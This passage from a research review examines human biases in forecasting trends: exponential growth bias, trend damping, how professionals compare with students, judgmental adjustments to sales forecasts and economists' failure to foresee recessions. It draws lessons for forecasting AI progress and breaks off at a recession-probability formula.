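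*Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) separates arithmetic errors, which a calculator can fix, from conceptual ones, such as not understanding how exponential growth works. It found that the amount people would pay for help with the arithmetic was hardly related to how much it helped them. Professional forecasters can avoid arithmetic errors by using spreadsheets, but they still have to choose a growth rate.

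### Logarithmic plots

Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and people are good at extending straight lines. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people on linear and exponential trends in scatterplots. Participants extended linear trends precisely and with little bias, but they consistently underestimated noisy exponential growth. This happened even when participants answered by pointing at the graph, so the bias is not just a difficulty with naming large numbers.

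Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, tested whether logarithmic plots help people extrapolate exponential growth. They showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of fictional epidemics and asked for the number of cases on day 30. The growth rates averaged between 31% and 38% a day. The vertical axis was either linear or logarithmic and ended at either 1,000 or 10,000 cases.

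At average growth of 31%, estimates from logarithmic plots were close to correct, and at 34% they were still better than those from linear plots. At higher rates, the linear plot with an axis up to 10,000 gave the worst estimates, while the other three formats did about equally well. A linear axis that extends far above the data makes early growth look flat, so its range can matter as much as the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale.

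The good result at 31% may be partly due to people forecasting less growth than the latest slope implied, in series where this happened to be right. To imitate the real epidemic, Hutzler and colleagues made the growth rate fall continuously, so the lines on the logarithmic plots were slightly curved. Extending the latest slope in a straight line would have given a forecast that was too high.

Logarithmic plots also cause errors. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, an experiment on graphs of exponential growth, logarithmic scales led to errors when people described the graph, although linear scales misled them when they made predictions. Small slips in pointing also produce large errors. On a ten-centimetre logarithmic axis from 1 to 10,000, pointing one centimetre too high multiplies the forecast by 2.5.

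Another remedy is to invert the series, for example by giving land per person instead of people per square kilometre. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people made smaller errors when they saw the process as a decrease. This is probably because the answer then has to lie between the latest value and zero, which limits how large the error can be.

### Trend damping

People also forecast too little growth when a series is not exponential. Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, gave 350 MBA students 18 series, which combined three kinds of trend, three levels of randomness and two ways of drawing the graph. Each student made a forecast and gave an uncertainty range. Lawrence and Makridakis compared the answers with those from simple regression, which fits a straight line to the past values.

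The students' forecasts differed from regression in how they responded to the trend and to the way the graph was drawn, but not in how they responded to randomness. The effect of the drawing is hard to defend, because regression gives the same forecast however the graph is drawn. The students' ranges also depended too little on randomness, which resembles the system neglect that Massey and Wu found with coloured balls.

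Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, cite this experiment as evidence that people's forecasts lie below rising trend lines and above falling ones. They tested three explanations for it:

- People start from the latest value, or from the average of the series, and adjust for the trend, but they stop too soon.
- The other series in the experiment influence people, who pull each forecast towards the average trend they have seen.
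- People have adapted to the growth rates of everyday life, where steep growth usually slows down.

The explanations lead to different predictions about shallow trends and about people who see only one series.

| Explanation | Shallow trend | Only one series |
|---|---|---|
| Too little adjustment | Less damping, but never a forecast above a rising trend | Damping |
| Influence of the other series | Too much growth if the other trends are steeper | No damping |
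| Adaptation to everyday growth | Too much growth | Damping if the trend is steep, too much growth if it is shallow |

In Harvey and Reimers' first experiment, people saw 50 past values of a company's sales and predicted the next eight, for 20 series in all. The analysis covered 662 participants. They damped most of the curves that were speeding up, forecasting less growth than the curve implied. On curves that were already flattening, they forecast more growth than the curve implied, which Harvey and Reimers call anti-damping. Starting from the latest value and adjusting too little can't explain anti-damping, because it would put forecasts below a rising trend.

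Two of the curves appeared in both versions of the experiment, alongside gentler curves in one version and generally steeper curves in the other. Participants forecast higher values for these two curves when the other curves were steeper. They saw the actual values and their score after every series, but this feedback did not remove the damping.

The second experiment used straight lines and paid people for accuracy. One group saw the five gentlest of eight lines and another group saw the five steepest, so two lines appeared in both sets. The results below are for the noisier series and cover the 243 people in the analysis, with gradients in pixels per period.

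| Actual gradient | Forecast by the group with gentle lines | Forecast by the group with steep lines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.20 | |
| 1.4 | 1.87 | |
| 2.2 | 2.28 | |
| 3.0 | 2.78 | 3.51 |
| 3.8 | 3.15 | 3.90 |
| 4.6 | | 4.39 |
| 5.4 | | 4.53 |
| 6.2 | | 4.89 |

In its forecasts, the group shown gentle lines doubled the gradient of the shallowest line and damped the steepest. For the same line, with a gradient of 3.0, people shown gentle lines forecast a gradient of 2.78 and people shown steep ones forecast 3.51, so the difference must come from the other lines each group had seen. A forecaster who works through a batch of series may make the same mistake, damping the steepest one simply because the rest are flatter.

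In the third experiment, each person saw only one series and got no feedback. People still damped straight lines and accelerating curves, so the mix of series can't be the whole explanation. They also anti-damped a flattening curve, as the adaptation account predicts.

Harvey and Reimers conclude that people have adapted to typical rates of growth and decay. This fits all three experiments, but the anti-damping in the third is fragile. It appeared among the 339 people left after the researchers removed extreme answers, but was not significant among all 450. Without that result, two effects together would explain the rest. Too little adjustment predicts damping in a single series, and influence from the other series can produce the anti-damping in the first two experiments. The experiments therefore show that too little adjustment isn't enough on its own, but they don't rule out that it contributes.

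Adaptation is also hard to measure on a screen. People may learn from experience that prices usually rise by a few per cent a year, but a rise of three pixels per period has no everyday counterpart. The same growth can also look steep or shallow depending on the scale of the axes.

Better evidence for adaptation comes from a 1983 study by Keren, which Harvey and Reimers describe. Keren showed people in Canada and Israel tables of food prices that had risen exponentially over four years and asked them to forecast later prices. Both groups damped the trend, but the Israelis, who had lived through much higher inflation, damped it much less. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but if experience does determine how much people damp a trend, they should damp most when growth is faster than anything they are used to.

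### The case for damping

In most of these experiments, the researchers generated the series from a formula that continued the trend, so damping counted as an error by design. Real trends often slow down, for example when a population runs out of food or a new product runs out of buyers, and growth that looked exponential at first turns into an S-curve. Lawrence and Makridakis wrote that damping seems to reflect "a good deal of common sense". Schonger and Sele (2021) treat exponential growth bias as an error in *Intuition and exponential growth*, but they also accept that an S-curve may be the better long-run model when resources are limited.

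Statisticians have built damping into their own methods. A damped-trend method estimates the current level and trend of a series, then shrinks the trend a little more at each step into the future:

forecast h steps ahead = level + trend × (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

Here φ is a number between 0 and 1. If the level is 100, the trend is 10 a period and φ is 0.8, the forecasts for the next three periods are 108, 114.4 and 119.5. Without damping they would be 110, 120 and 130. The damped forecast never passes 140, however many periods ahead it extends.

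Harvey and Reimers report that in 1985 Gardner and McKenzie compared damped and undamped versions of one such method on the 1,001 real series of a large forecasting competition. Damping improved forecasts for longer horizons, and a similar comparison on the 3,003 series of a later competition confirmed this. Gardner and McKenzie also concluded that noisier series should be damped more, and participants in Harvey and Reimers's first experiment did damp noisier series more.

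This is a good defence of damping as a general habit. But the competition results are averages over thousands of series, so they can't show that damping suits a particular one. They also don't show that people damp by the right amount, and they don't justify the answers of the Swiss students, who were told the growth rate and didn't have to predict it.

### When damping helps and when it costs

Suppose a forecaster always expects growth to continue at half its recent rate, and forecasts two series five years ahead. Both series start at 100. One doubles every year (100% growth), so the forecaster expects 50% a year. The other grows by 3% a year, so the forecaster expects 1.5%.

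| Recent growth | What happens next | Actual value | Trend extrapolation | Damped forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% a year | Growth continues | 3,200 | 3,200 | 759 |
| 100% a year | Growth halves at once | 759 | 3,200 | 759 |
| 3% a year | Growth continues | 115.9 | 115.9 | 107.7 |
| 3% a year | Growth halves at once | 107.7 | 115.9 | 107.7 |

For the slow series, it makes little difference whether the forecaster damps the trend or extrapolates it. The damped forecast is 7% too low if growth continues, and trend extrapolation is 8% too high if growth halves. For the doubling series, the wrong choice is off by a factor of more than four in either direction. The habit of damping is the same in both cases, but it has rarely led to large errors for people who learned it on prices and sales.

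The date of the slowdown also matters, because a forecaster who correctly expects one can still do worse than someone who ignores the possibility. If the doubling series keeps doubling for three years and then grows 50% a year, it reaches 1,800 after five years. The damped forecast of 759 is then too low by a factor of 2.4, while trend extrapolation, at 3,200, is too high by a factor of 1.8.

Over one year the gap is much smaller, since the damped forecast is 150 and the trend reaches 200. Forecasters therefore learn little from short forecasts about how inaccurate damping can be over five years.

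Suppose an engineer and a colleague both forecast 759 for the doubling series. The engineer has calculated that electricity supplies will limit growth to 50% a year from now on, while the colleague has looked at the curve and drawn a continuation that felt steep enough. If growth slows as the engineer expects, both forecasts are accurate, but only the engineer foresaw a break. If the series keeps doubling, the engineer wrongly predicted a break, while the colleague only misjudged where the existing trend was going. We can't tell from the number alone whether a forecaster expected a break, and the same problem arises with expert forecasts of AI benchmarks and training compute that fall below the trend.

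## Professionals and students compared

Most participants in the experiments on detecting change and extending growth were students or volunteers who saw only a graph or a few numbers. Professionals might do better because they have practised reading such series or know what makes the series change. To find out whether they do better, an experimenter has to give both groups the same task. If students forecast one series and professionals another, a difference in accuracy may just mean that one series was harder.

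### Kinds of expert

Several kinds of people count as experts in AI forecasting:

- A subject specialist knows what drives a series. An AI researcher, for example, may know that a laboratory has started to train a much larger model.
- A statistician knows how to separate a trend from noise, whatever the series measures.
- A superforecaster has a record of accurate forecasts, often on subjects outside their own profession.

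Specialists and statisticians usually qualify as experts through their training or job and can have long careers without anyone scoring their forecasts, whereas superforecasters qualify through their forecasting scores. One person can belong to more than one group.

Researchers who compared professionals with students have mostly recruited subject specialists from finance, such as analysts, traders and portfolio managers. One team recruited business forecasters, whose skills are closer to a statistician's, and one early experiment included statisticians. None chose people for their past accuracy, so superforecasters may do better or worse than these results suggest.

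### Charts without names or news

In *Financial Forecasting in the Lab and the Field*, Bao, Corgnet and colleagues (2022) had the same people forecast with and without background information. The professionals were certified financial analysts in Japan who averaged more than ten years of experience. The students attended Osaka University, one of the country's most selective. The table gives the difference between the two groups' errors, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for scores on a reasoning test.

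| Task | Analysts | Students | Analysts' error compared with students' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 212 | 228 | 0.005 higher |
| Unnamed shares, monthly data | 174 | 206 | 0.039 lower |
| Unnamed shares, daily data | 198 | 221 | 0.055 higher |
| Nikkei share index | 153 | 155 | 0.232 lower |

In a random walk, each step is independent of the steps before it. Bao and colleagues told participants that each step went up or down as if decided by a fair coin toss. Participants then named the price at which they would sell an asset worth 100 points if the next step was up and nothing if it was down. The best answer was always 50, but answers in both groups missed it by about 20 points on average. Some participants may have disliked risk or misunderstood the payment rule, but the analysts, with ten years in finance, showed no visible advantage over the students in recognising pure noise.

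With the monthly data, some participants saw a chart of prices and had to forecast the return (the percentage change in price), or saw returns and had to forecast the price. The analysts did better than the students at this, but they had no advantage when the chart and the answer used the same unit. Their advantage seems to have come from converting between prices and returns rather than from reading the chart. The daily charts looked like the ones analysts use at work, yet the analysts did slightly worse on them than the students.

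These differences could still be due to chance, since comparing the groups on four tasks makes at least one chance difference more likely. After a standard correction for this, the p-values for the three share tasks are all about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Bao and colleagues respond that their hypothesis required only two tests, one for the three laboratory tasks together and one for the Nikkei.

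Another 149 students, from a less selective university, also did the laboratory tasks. They did significantly worse than both the analysts and the Osaka students on the random walk and the monthly data. The choice of students can therefore matter more than the difference between students and professionals.

Glaser, Langer and Weber gave artificial price charts to MBA students and to professionals from a large bank's trading room (*On the Trend Recognition and Forecasting Ability of Professional Traders*). Each chart came from a process that trended either up or down, and participants stated how likely each trend was. The task resembled Massey and Wu's task with coloured balls, except that the hidden process never changed partway through. According to Bao and colleagues, the two groups were equally good at identifying the trend.

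Participants' probabilities were too cautious, especially when the chart was long or the two processes were easy to tell apart. This resembles system neglect, since people underreacted most when the evidence was strongest. But when the same people gave a range for where the price would go next, their ranges were too narrow, a sign of overconfidence. The form of the question affected professionals as well as students, so a forecaster who seems unsure whether a trend exists may still be too confident about where it will lead.

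Muradoglu (2002), in *Portfolio Managers' and Novices' Forecasts of Risk and Return*, compared 35 Turkish stock market professionals with 45 business students. Participants saw 24 weeks of prices for six unnamed shares, three rising and three falling, and forecast the price between one and twelve weeks ahead. The charts were in fact disguised data from the Istanbul share index. Expertise had no significant overall effect on the price changes people expected. Over horizons of up to four weeks, professionals expected trends to continue, while the students' tendency to do so was weaker and mostly not significant. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show which group forecast better.

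### Choosing a forecasting model

Many business forecasters choose a statistical model to produce a forecast rather than drawing one by hand. Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues (2018), in *Judgmental Selection of Forecasting Models*, tested this skill on 693 people, including 487 students and 90 practitioners. Participants saw five years of monthly data for each of 32 real but unnamed series. Half of them picked one of four models from a list. The others judged whether the series had a trend and whether it had a seasonal pattern, and their answers determined the model. The researchers then compared each model's forecasts with the actual data for the following twelve months.

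Practitioners and students did about equally well. The only significant difference was that practitioners were more accurate on one error measure when they had judged trend and seasonality separately. A participant's role explained so little that Petropoulos and colleagues dropped it from their statistical model. Differences between series were far larger than differences between people, with standard deviations of 0.56 and 0.03 on the same error measure.

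The design partly explains why people differed so little. Participants could only choose among four models, so nobody could give a wild forecast, and a practitioner who knew why a company's sales were about to change could not use that knowledge. Both models with a trend damped it, so participants could not continue a trend at full strength.

A model with a trend turned out to be best for 44% of the series. The participants as a group chose one about half the time, while the standard algorithm for choosing a model did so for 22% of the series. People also avoided the worst of the four models more often than the algorithm did. Petropoulos and colleagues conclude that students are acceptable participants for behavioural experiments on forecasting, which is reasonable for tasks like this one, where neither students nor professionals have any information beyond the data.

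### Growth at a stated rate

Experts have a clearer advantage when they know a relevant formula. In *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth*, Christandl and Fetchenhauer (2009) tested how well people estimate the effect of economic growth in four experiments. Both experts and laypeople clearly underestimated the effect for growth rates above 1%, but the experts' error was smaller. Describing the task as a financial investment slightly improved the estimates, and paying people for accuracy made no difference.

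The blog post *Pessimistic Bias Strikes Again?* quotes some of the figures. The right answer to one question was total growth of 238.64%, which is what 5% a year produces in 25 years. About 90% of participants gave a lower answer, and only 10–15% came between half and double the right one. Most therefore guessed less than half the right answer, which is lower even than the 125% they would have got by adding up 5% twenty-five times and ignoring compounding.

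This is the most direct evidence that experts show exponential growth bias too, though less strongly than students.

### Forecasts with real information

In their last task, Bao and colleagues asked participants to forecast the closing value of the Nikkei, Japan's main share index, three to four weeks ahead. Participants had several days to answer and could use any source, including news and data services. About three-quarters of the analysts had forecast the index in the past year, while the typical student had never done so.

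The analysts' average error was 5.1%, compared with 7.1% for the students. But the median errors were almost identical, at 4.7% for the analysts and 4.6% for the students. Some students made very large errors, which caused the gap in the averages. The analysts may have known which values were implausible without having any special insight into where the index was going.

Both groups also did worse than the no-change forecast, which had an average error of 2.1%. They predicted larger changes than occurred. The analysts' forecasts differed from the latest value by 3.9% on average and the students' by 5.6%, but the index moved much less.

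The payment rule may have contributed to the no-change forecast's lead. In each round, only the most accurate analyst and the most accurate student won a prize. Participants who thought the index would stay near its latest value could expect many others to say the same, so they might have had a better chance of winning with a bolder forecast. Some forecasts may therefore have differed from what participants believed. But the rule was the same for both groups, so it doesn't explain why the analysts did better than the students.

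Bao and colleagues attribute much of the analysts' advantage to financial literacy, which they measured with a 12-question quiz. The analysts averaged 10.9 correct answers and the students 8.3. Adjusting for these scores reduced the analysts' estimated advantage on the Nikkei by 62%. Reasoning ability could not explain the advantage, because the two groups scored similarly on a reasoning test. Among the analysts, years of experience did not predict accuracy. Differences in effort and the use of paid data services accounted for only a small part of the gap.

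The quiz result doesn't show that teaching people finance would make them better forecasters. Almost all the analysts who took the quiz scored very high, so it is hard to separate financial literacy from the other differences between analysts and students. A low score may also identify the students who were likely to give wild answers about a share index they had never followed.

In Muradoglu's experiment, professionals and students differed significantly once they were forecasting real shares rather than unnamed charts. The professionals generally expected larger price rises and gave ranges that leaned less towards high prices. But participants chose which shares to forecast, so the groups may have differed partly because they picked different companies. Muradoglu suggests that participants may have chosen shares they expected to rise.

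Everyone forecast the real Istanbul index, which makes that comparison fairer. When the index had been falling, 82% of all participants predicted a recovery within twelve weeks, but none predicted a fall when it had been rising. In a 1997 experiment, O'Connor and colleagues also found that people tended to expect falling series to reverse. That expectation was reasonable in Turkey at the time, because high inflation tended to push share prices up in the long run. Predicting a recovery can therefore be a sensible use of contextual knowledge when the series is real, even though the same forecast can be a bias when the series is artificial.

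### When more knowledge made forecasts worse

*Probabilistic Forecasts of Stock Prices and Earnings* (Yates, McDaniel and Brown, 1991) compared 14 undergraduates with 17 graduate students of business. No full-time professionals took part, but the graduate students had taken more finance courses. Ten of them had some work experience related to finance, as did 3 of the undergraduates. Both groups forecast share prices and earnings for 31 American companies in the first quarter of 1986. They received past figures for each company, had ten days to answer and could consult any source except each other.

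Each student divided 100% among six ranges for the change in a share price, such as a rise of 5–10%. Yates and colleagues compared these probabilities with the outcome, counting the range that occurred as 1 and the others as 0. The score was the sum of the six squared differences, so 0 was perfect and 2 was the worst possible. Giving every range the same probability always produces a score of about 0.83.

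| Forecaster | Share prices | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, median | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| Graduate students, median | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Past frequencies | 0.73 | 0.78 |

These scores are poor. Someone who picked two ranges at random and gave each a 50% probability would score 0.5 if the outcome fell in either range and 1.5 if it didn't, for an average of 1.17. Both groups did about as well as this when forecasting share prices.

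The graduates did worse than the undergraduates because their forecasts varied more between companies, in ways unrelated to what happened. Yates and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that the graduates relied on signs they wrongly believed were predictive. An undergraduate who knew of fewer such signs had less reason to treat the companies differently. Yates and colleagues can't rule out that the graduates noticed useful signs but used them badly.

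The prize rule gave students another reason to vary their forecasts. Yates and colleagues chose a score that rewards honest probabilities, but they gave bonuses to the five students with the best results. A student who wants to finish near the top may do better by taking risks than by giving cautious probabilities. The graduates may have been more willing to take such risks, but the results don't show whether they were.

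Yates and colleagues followed up a 1972 experiment by Staël von Holstein, in which 72 people forecast 12 share prices every two weeks. Statisticians were the most accurate group, followed by stock market experts, business students, business teachers and bankers. Only three people did better than they would have by assigning equal probabilities to every outcome. Participants received feedback on their accuracy every two weeks for 20 weeks but hardly improved. The stock market experts beat the students but the bankers didn't, so professionals were not consistently better or worse than students.

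Knowledge also made forecasts worse in a comparison of currency forecasters. Novices who saw only past values of the euro–dollar exchange rate forecast it more accurately than professionals did. The professionals consistently expected the latest change in the rate to reverse, while the novices expected trends to continue. The professionals apparently put too much weight on the rate's fundamental value, the rate that economic conditions seem to justify. Forecasters who habitually expect a return to that value raise false alarms during any long movement away from it.

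The currency comparison is less controlled than the others. The novices made their forecasts in a laboratory, while the professionals made theirs elsewhere and may have had aims besides accuracy, such as defending a view to clients. Still, the professionals erred in a clear direction, so they are unlikely to have been simply careless.

### What the experts knew and whether it helped

Expertise seems at first to help when a task contains cues that the expert knows, and to make little difference when the series has no context. The results without context mostly fit this pattern. Professionals did about as well as students on random walks, artificial trends and model selection. They had small advantages where they had to convert units or compound a growth rate.

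Results were mixed when forecasters had context. Analysts forecast the Nikkei better than students did, but better-informed people did worse on American shares and the euro–dollar rate. Knowing more cues helps only if the cues predict the outcome and the forecaster gives them the right weight. Yates and colleagues point out that when an outcome has many causes, experience alone may never correct a false belief about them. An AI researcher who has lived through two or three trend breaks has had few chances to learn which warning signs were reliable.

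Markets are also an unusually hard place to show expertise. When traders learn something that will affect a share's price, they buy or sell the share, so the price soon reflects what they know. If prices already contain all public information, even an excellent analyst can't use that information to predict the next movement. Benchmark scores don't adjust in this way. If researchers learn that a developer will soon release a much larger model, they can still use that knowledge to predict later scores, because it doesn't raise current ones. The finance experiments may therefore understate how much specialists' knowledge can help in forecasting AI.

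Armstrong and Collopy's review of company forecasting supports this, since experts' knowledge of recent or coming changes helped there. But slower feedback, another difference from market analysts, may work against AI specialists. An analyst can check a monthly Nikkei forecast twelve times a year, while someone who forecasts AI capabilities several years ahead may have to wait that long to check the result.

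Some of the findings are uncertain because the samples were small. Muradoglu studied 35 professionals and Yates and colleagues studied 17 graduates, so both studies could easily have missed a moderate difference. Bao and colleagues aimed for a sample large enough to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation but ended up with slightly fewer people. Their random-walk result is good evidence against a large advantage for analysts, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

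The number of outcomes matters as well as the number of forecasters. Bao and colleagues collected 717 Nikkei forecasts from analysts and 538 from students, but they covered only six closing values in 2021. The no-change forecast did well partly because the index was fairly steady over those months. In a year with a crash, its lead, and perhaps the gap between analysts and students, could have been very different.

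The professionals who took part may also be unusual. Bao and colleagues invited more than 16,000 Japanese analysts, and 1.6% registered. In Petropoulos and colleagues' experiment, 67% of practitioners finished the task, compared with 83% of students. If mainly the keenest practitioners finished, the comparison may make professionals look better than they are.

Weak incentives are a less convincing explanation for the professionals' modest results. Muradoglu paid participants nothing, but Bao and colleagues paid analysts five times as much as students for the laboratory tasks, to match the difference in their wages. The analysts earned an average of ¥1,362 for the random-walk task, which took about 20 minutes. At their normal hourly pay of about ¥4,300, they would have earned about ¥1,430 in that time. The analysts had their largest advantage in the Nikkei task, even though its prize was comparatively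 small.

### Trend breaks in the comparisons

None of these experiments tested professionals and students at a trend break that the researchers had identified in advance. Glaser and colleagues kept the trend constant within each chart, Christandl and Fetchenhauer kept the growth rate constant, and Bao and colleagues used random walks without a trend. The real series may well have contained breaks, but the researchers did not compare the groups' accuracy before and after them.

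The first quarter of 1986 comes closest to a trend break. In the past data that Yates and colleagues gave the students, about 28% of quarterly price changes were rises of more than 10%. In the quarter the students forecast, 61% of the shares rose by more than 10%. The undergraduates and graduates gave similar average probabilities to each range of price change, so the graduates' extra training does not seem to have helped them foresee the rally. But this was one unusual quarter, not necessarily a lasting change, and none of the students were professionals.

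In a 2020 experiment by Schwaiger and others, described by Bao and colleagues, both professionals and students expected higher prices after a share had fallen and recovered than after it had risen and fallen back. Both groups seem to have expected the latest direction to continue, which is a hint about how professionals would react after a change in trend.

In a 2007 experiment by Alevy, Haigh and List, finance professionals were better than students at judging how precise signals were. Professionals may therefore be less prone to system neglect than the students in Massey and Wu's experiments. However, the professionals' better judgement did not lead to significantly higher earnings.

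Student results are therefore a reasonable first guess about how professionals would judge unlabelled graphs, but a much poorer guide to forecasts that depend on knowing why a trend might break. To measure the value of that knowledge, an experimenter could give AI researchers, statisticians, superforecasters and students the same real series, some with breaks and some without. Half of each group would see what the series measured and the news available at the time, while the others would see only the numbers. If the AI researchers outperformed the other groups only when they had the labels and news, their advantage would come from what they know about AI rather than from skill at reading graphs. The series without breaks would show whether the same knowledge also leads them to raise more false alarms.

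## Professional forecasters at real turning points

Companies, economists and energy experts forecast series whose background they know, and researchers have checked many of these forecasts against what happened. Sales forecasters often predicted changes that didn't come. Economists missed almost every recession a year ahead. Energy experts expected the cost of solar power to fall much more slowly than it did.

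### Sales forecasts and broken legs

At many companies, software forecasts each product's sales by extrapolating past sales, and a planner then accepts or changes the forecast. The companies record both versions, so researchers can compare them with actual sales and see whether the planner's change helped.

Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, in *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, measure an adjustment by the share of the software's error that it removes:

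β = (adjusted forecast − software's forecast) / (actual sales − software's forecast)

A β of 1 is a perfect adjustment, and a β of 0.5 removes half the error. Any value between 0 and 2 makes the forecast more accurate. A negative β means the planner moved the forecast in the wrong direction, and a β above 2 means the planner moved it in the right direction but more than twice as far as needed. Suppose the software forecasts 600 units, the planner raises this to 650, and the company sells 580. Then β is 50 divided by −20, or −2.5, and the error has grown from 20 units to 70. An adjustment in the right direction helps even if it is too small, so the direction matters more than the exact size.

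The best reason to override a formula is known as a broken leg, after an example by the psychologist Paul Meehl. In the example, a formula predicts, usually correctly, that a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for past data to show how much weight to give them, but people can judge that with common sense.

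In a company, a broken leg might be a strike or a rival's new product. Higher sales every December don't qualify, because the software already includes them in the seasonal pattern. The planner's information also has to be reliable, since a rumour of a strike may not justify any change. Petropoulos and colleagues list some worse reasons for adjusting a forecast, such as matching it to senior managers' targets, gaining a sense of ownership, or mistaking noise for a change.

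In *On Knowing When to Switch from Quantitative to Judgemental Forecasts*, Sanders and Ritzman (1991) used a sample of real business series to test when judgement beats a formula. Judgement was better at estimating the size, onset and duration of temporary changes, while quantitative methods were better when the pattern stayed constant. A simple rule for switching between them significantly reduced the error. In a 1992 follow-up, they found that contextual knowledge helped forecasters more than technical training did.

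These results support the broken-leg argument, but they concern temporary changes, after which sales return to their old pattern. A company that plans a promotion knows when it will start and end. Nobody schedules a lasting trend break, so skill at forecasting sales during promotions may not carry over to one.

### Which adjustments helped

Fildes and Goodwin (2007) collected more than 60,000 forecasts for *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* from four companies in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a subsidiary of an American drug company and a maker of cleaning products. Planners adjusted 75% of the software's forecasts on average, and 91% at the food company. Decisive facts that the software misses can't be that common, so many of these adjustments must have had weaker grounds.

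At the three companies other than the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones had little effect and sometimes made the forecast worse. Fildes and Goodwin explain that planners make large adjustments only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. If that is right, the size of an adjustment reflects how much the planner knows, and planners wouldn't gain anything by doubling their small adjustments.

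Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward adjustments at the three companies were in the wrong direction. If these companies had made only the downward adjustments, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which planners may pick up from colleagues in sales and marketing.

Percentage errors exaggerate this contrast. A company that forecasts 100 units and sells 50 has an error of 100%, while one that forecasts 50 and sells 100 has an error of 50%, so missing by a factor of two produces a larger error when the forecast is too high. But many of the adjustments were in the wrong direction, and that count doesn't depend on how the researchers measured error.

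The retailer's results looked much worse, with upward adjustments raising its average error from 32% to 65%. But its forecasters were actually estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, even though they called this a forecast, so it was unfair to compare their figures with actual sales. Expert forecasts of AI can have the same problem if one person gives a most likely value and another gives a cautious upper limit.

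In review meetings, Fildes and Goodwin heard managers explain almost every movement in the sales graphs. Managers said that customers had bought early one year to beat a price rise, and that they had not done so the year before because interest rates were high. A planner who can explain every random movement will keep finding apparent reasons to override the statistical forecast.

Planners at one company also refused to use sales data more than three years old because "back then the trends were different". They had assumed a past trend break without testing for one. Some planners fitted their formulas to only six months of data, which made the software's forecasts worse and gave the planners more to correct.

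Planners have some skill at choosing which forecasts to adjust. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, company studies by Mathews and Diamantopoulos in the 1980s found that forecasters were more likely to change the forecasts that would otherwise have had the largest errors. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues report in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting* that a more recent analysis of data from many companies found limits to adjustment and scope for removing systematic errors.

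### Economists and recessions

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared forecasts of yearly GDP growth with the outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They counted any year in which output fell as a recession and any forecast of negative growth as a warning. Recessions made up 153 of the 1,306 country-years, or 12%. The table gives the results for the consensus, the average forecast of private economists.

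| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 38% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 44% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 76% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 78% |

In April, economists almost never forecast a recession for the following year. They foresaw 3% of the recessions and raised false alarms for 0.7% of the other years. Of the 70 recessions before 2008, they foresaw none by April of the year before and only one by October.

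The five recessions that economists predicted a year ahead may not have been turning points. In 47 of the 153 recessions listed in An and colleagues' appendix, output had also fallen the year before. Greece counts as six recessions because its output fell every year from 2008 to 2013, so anyone who predicted a fall for 2012 was predicting that a recession would continue. Economists missed nearly all the recessions a year ahead, even though almost a third of them involved no new trend break.

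Forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were nearly the same, missing 147 recessions in April of the year before. The IMF did worse in a separate count by the economist Andrew Brigden, reported by BNN Bloomberg (2019). In that count, the IMF had projected fewer than a quarter of downturns since 1988 by the spring of the year they occurred, compared with 53% by April of that year in An and colleagues' figures. Brigden's count includes very small economies such as Nauru, which may be harder to forecast.

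Economists had lowered their growth forecasts for 134 of the 153 recession years by the previous October, but the average forecast was still 4.8 percentage points too high. It was 2 points too high by April of the recession year and 0.4 points too high by October.

Economists made these cuts gradually. An and colleagues found that a cut of one point between October and April was followed, on average, by a further cut of 0.35 points between April and October. If economists had used all new information at once, the first cut would not have helped predict the second, which would have depended only on later news. The economist William Nordhaus had described this pattern in 1987 as breaking the news to ourselves slowly. Similarly, people in Massey and Wu's experiment adjusted their probabilities too little after each coloured ball.

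In recession years, though, An and colleagues found no significant link between one forecast revision and the next. Economists seem to take in news more quickly when it is very bad. Slow updating therefore explains part of their forecasting record, but probably not their failure to see recessions coming at all.

### Why economists stayed close to normal growth

An and colleagues offer three kinds of explanation. Economists may lack the information to foresee a recession, they may have little incentive to predict one, or they may be reluctant to give up their earlier views. The results changed little when the study left out recessions that follow a currency or debt crisis, which might seem especially hard to foresee.

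Economists also missed booms, which An and colleagues define as years with growth more than one standard deviation above the country's average. Even in December of a boom year, the average forecast was about 1.5 percentage points too low. An and colleagues take this as some evidence that forecasters lacked information rather than incentives. It does count against the idea that economists only avoid giving bad news. But an economist who fears looking foolish has a reason to avoid any extreme forecast, good or bad, so the missed booms don't rule out incentives as an explanation.

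This measure is also hard on economists. Suppose an economist sees a 30% chance that output will fall by 3% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%. Their average forecast is 1.2% growth, which counts as a miss if a recession comes, even though they thought a recession was two and a half times as likely as usual. The consensus forecast also hides any minority who predicted a recession. A fairer test would use the probabilities that economists gave.

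### Recession probabilities and the yield curve

The American Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected such probabilities since 1968. Each quarter, a panel of typically about 34 forecasters gives the chance that real GDP will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four. Rudebusch and Williams (2008), in *Forecasting Recessions*, compared the panel's average answers with a simple model:

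chance that GDP falls = N(a + bS)

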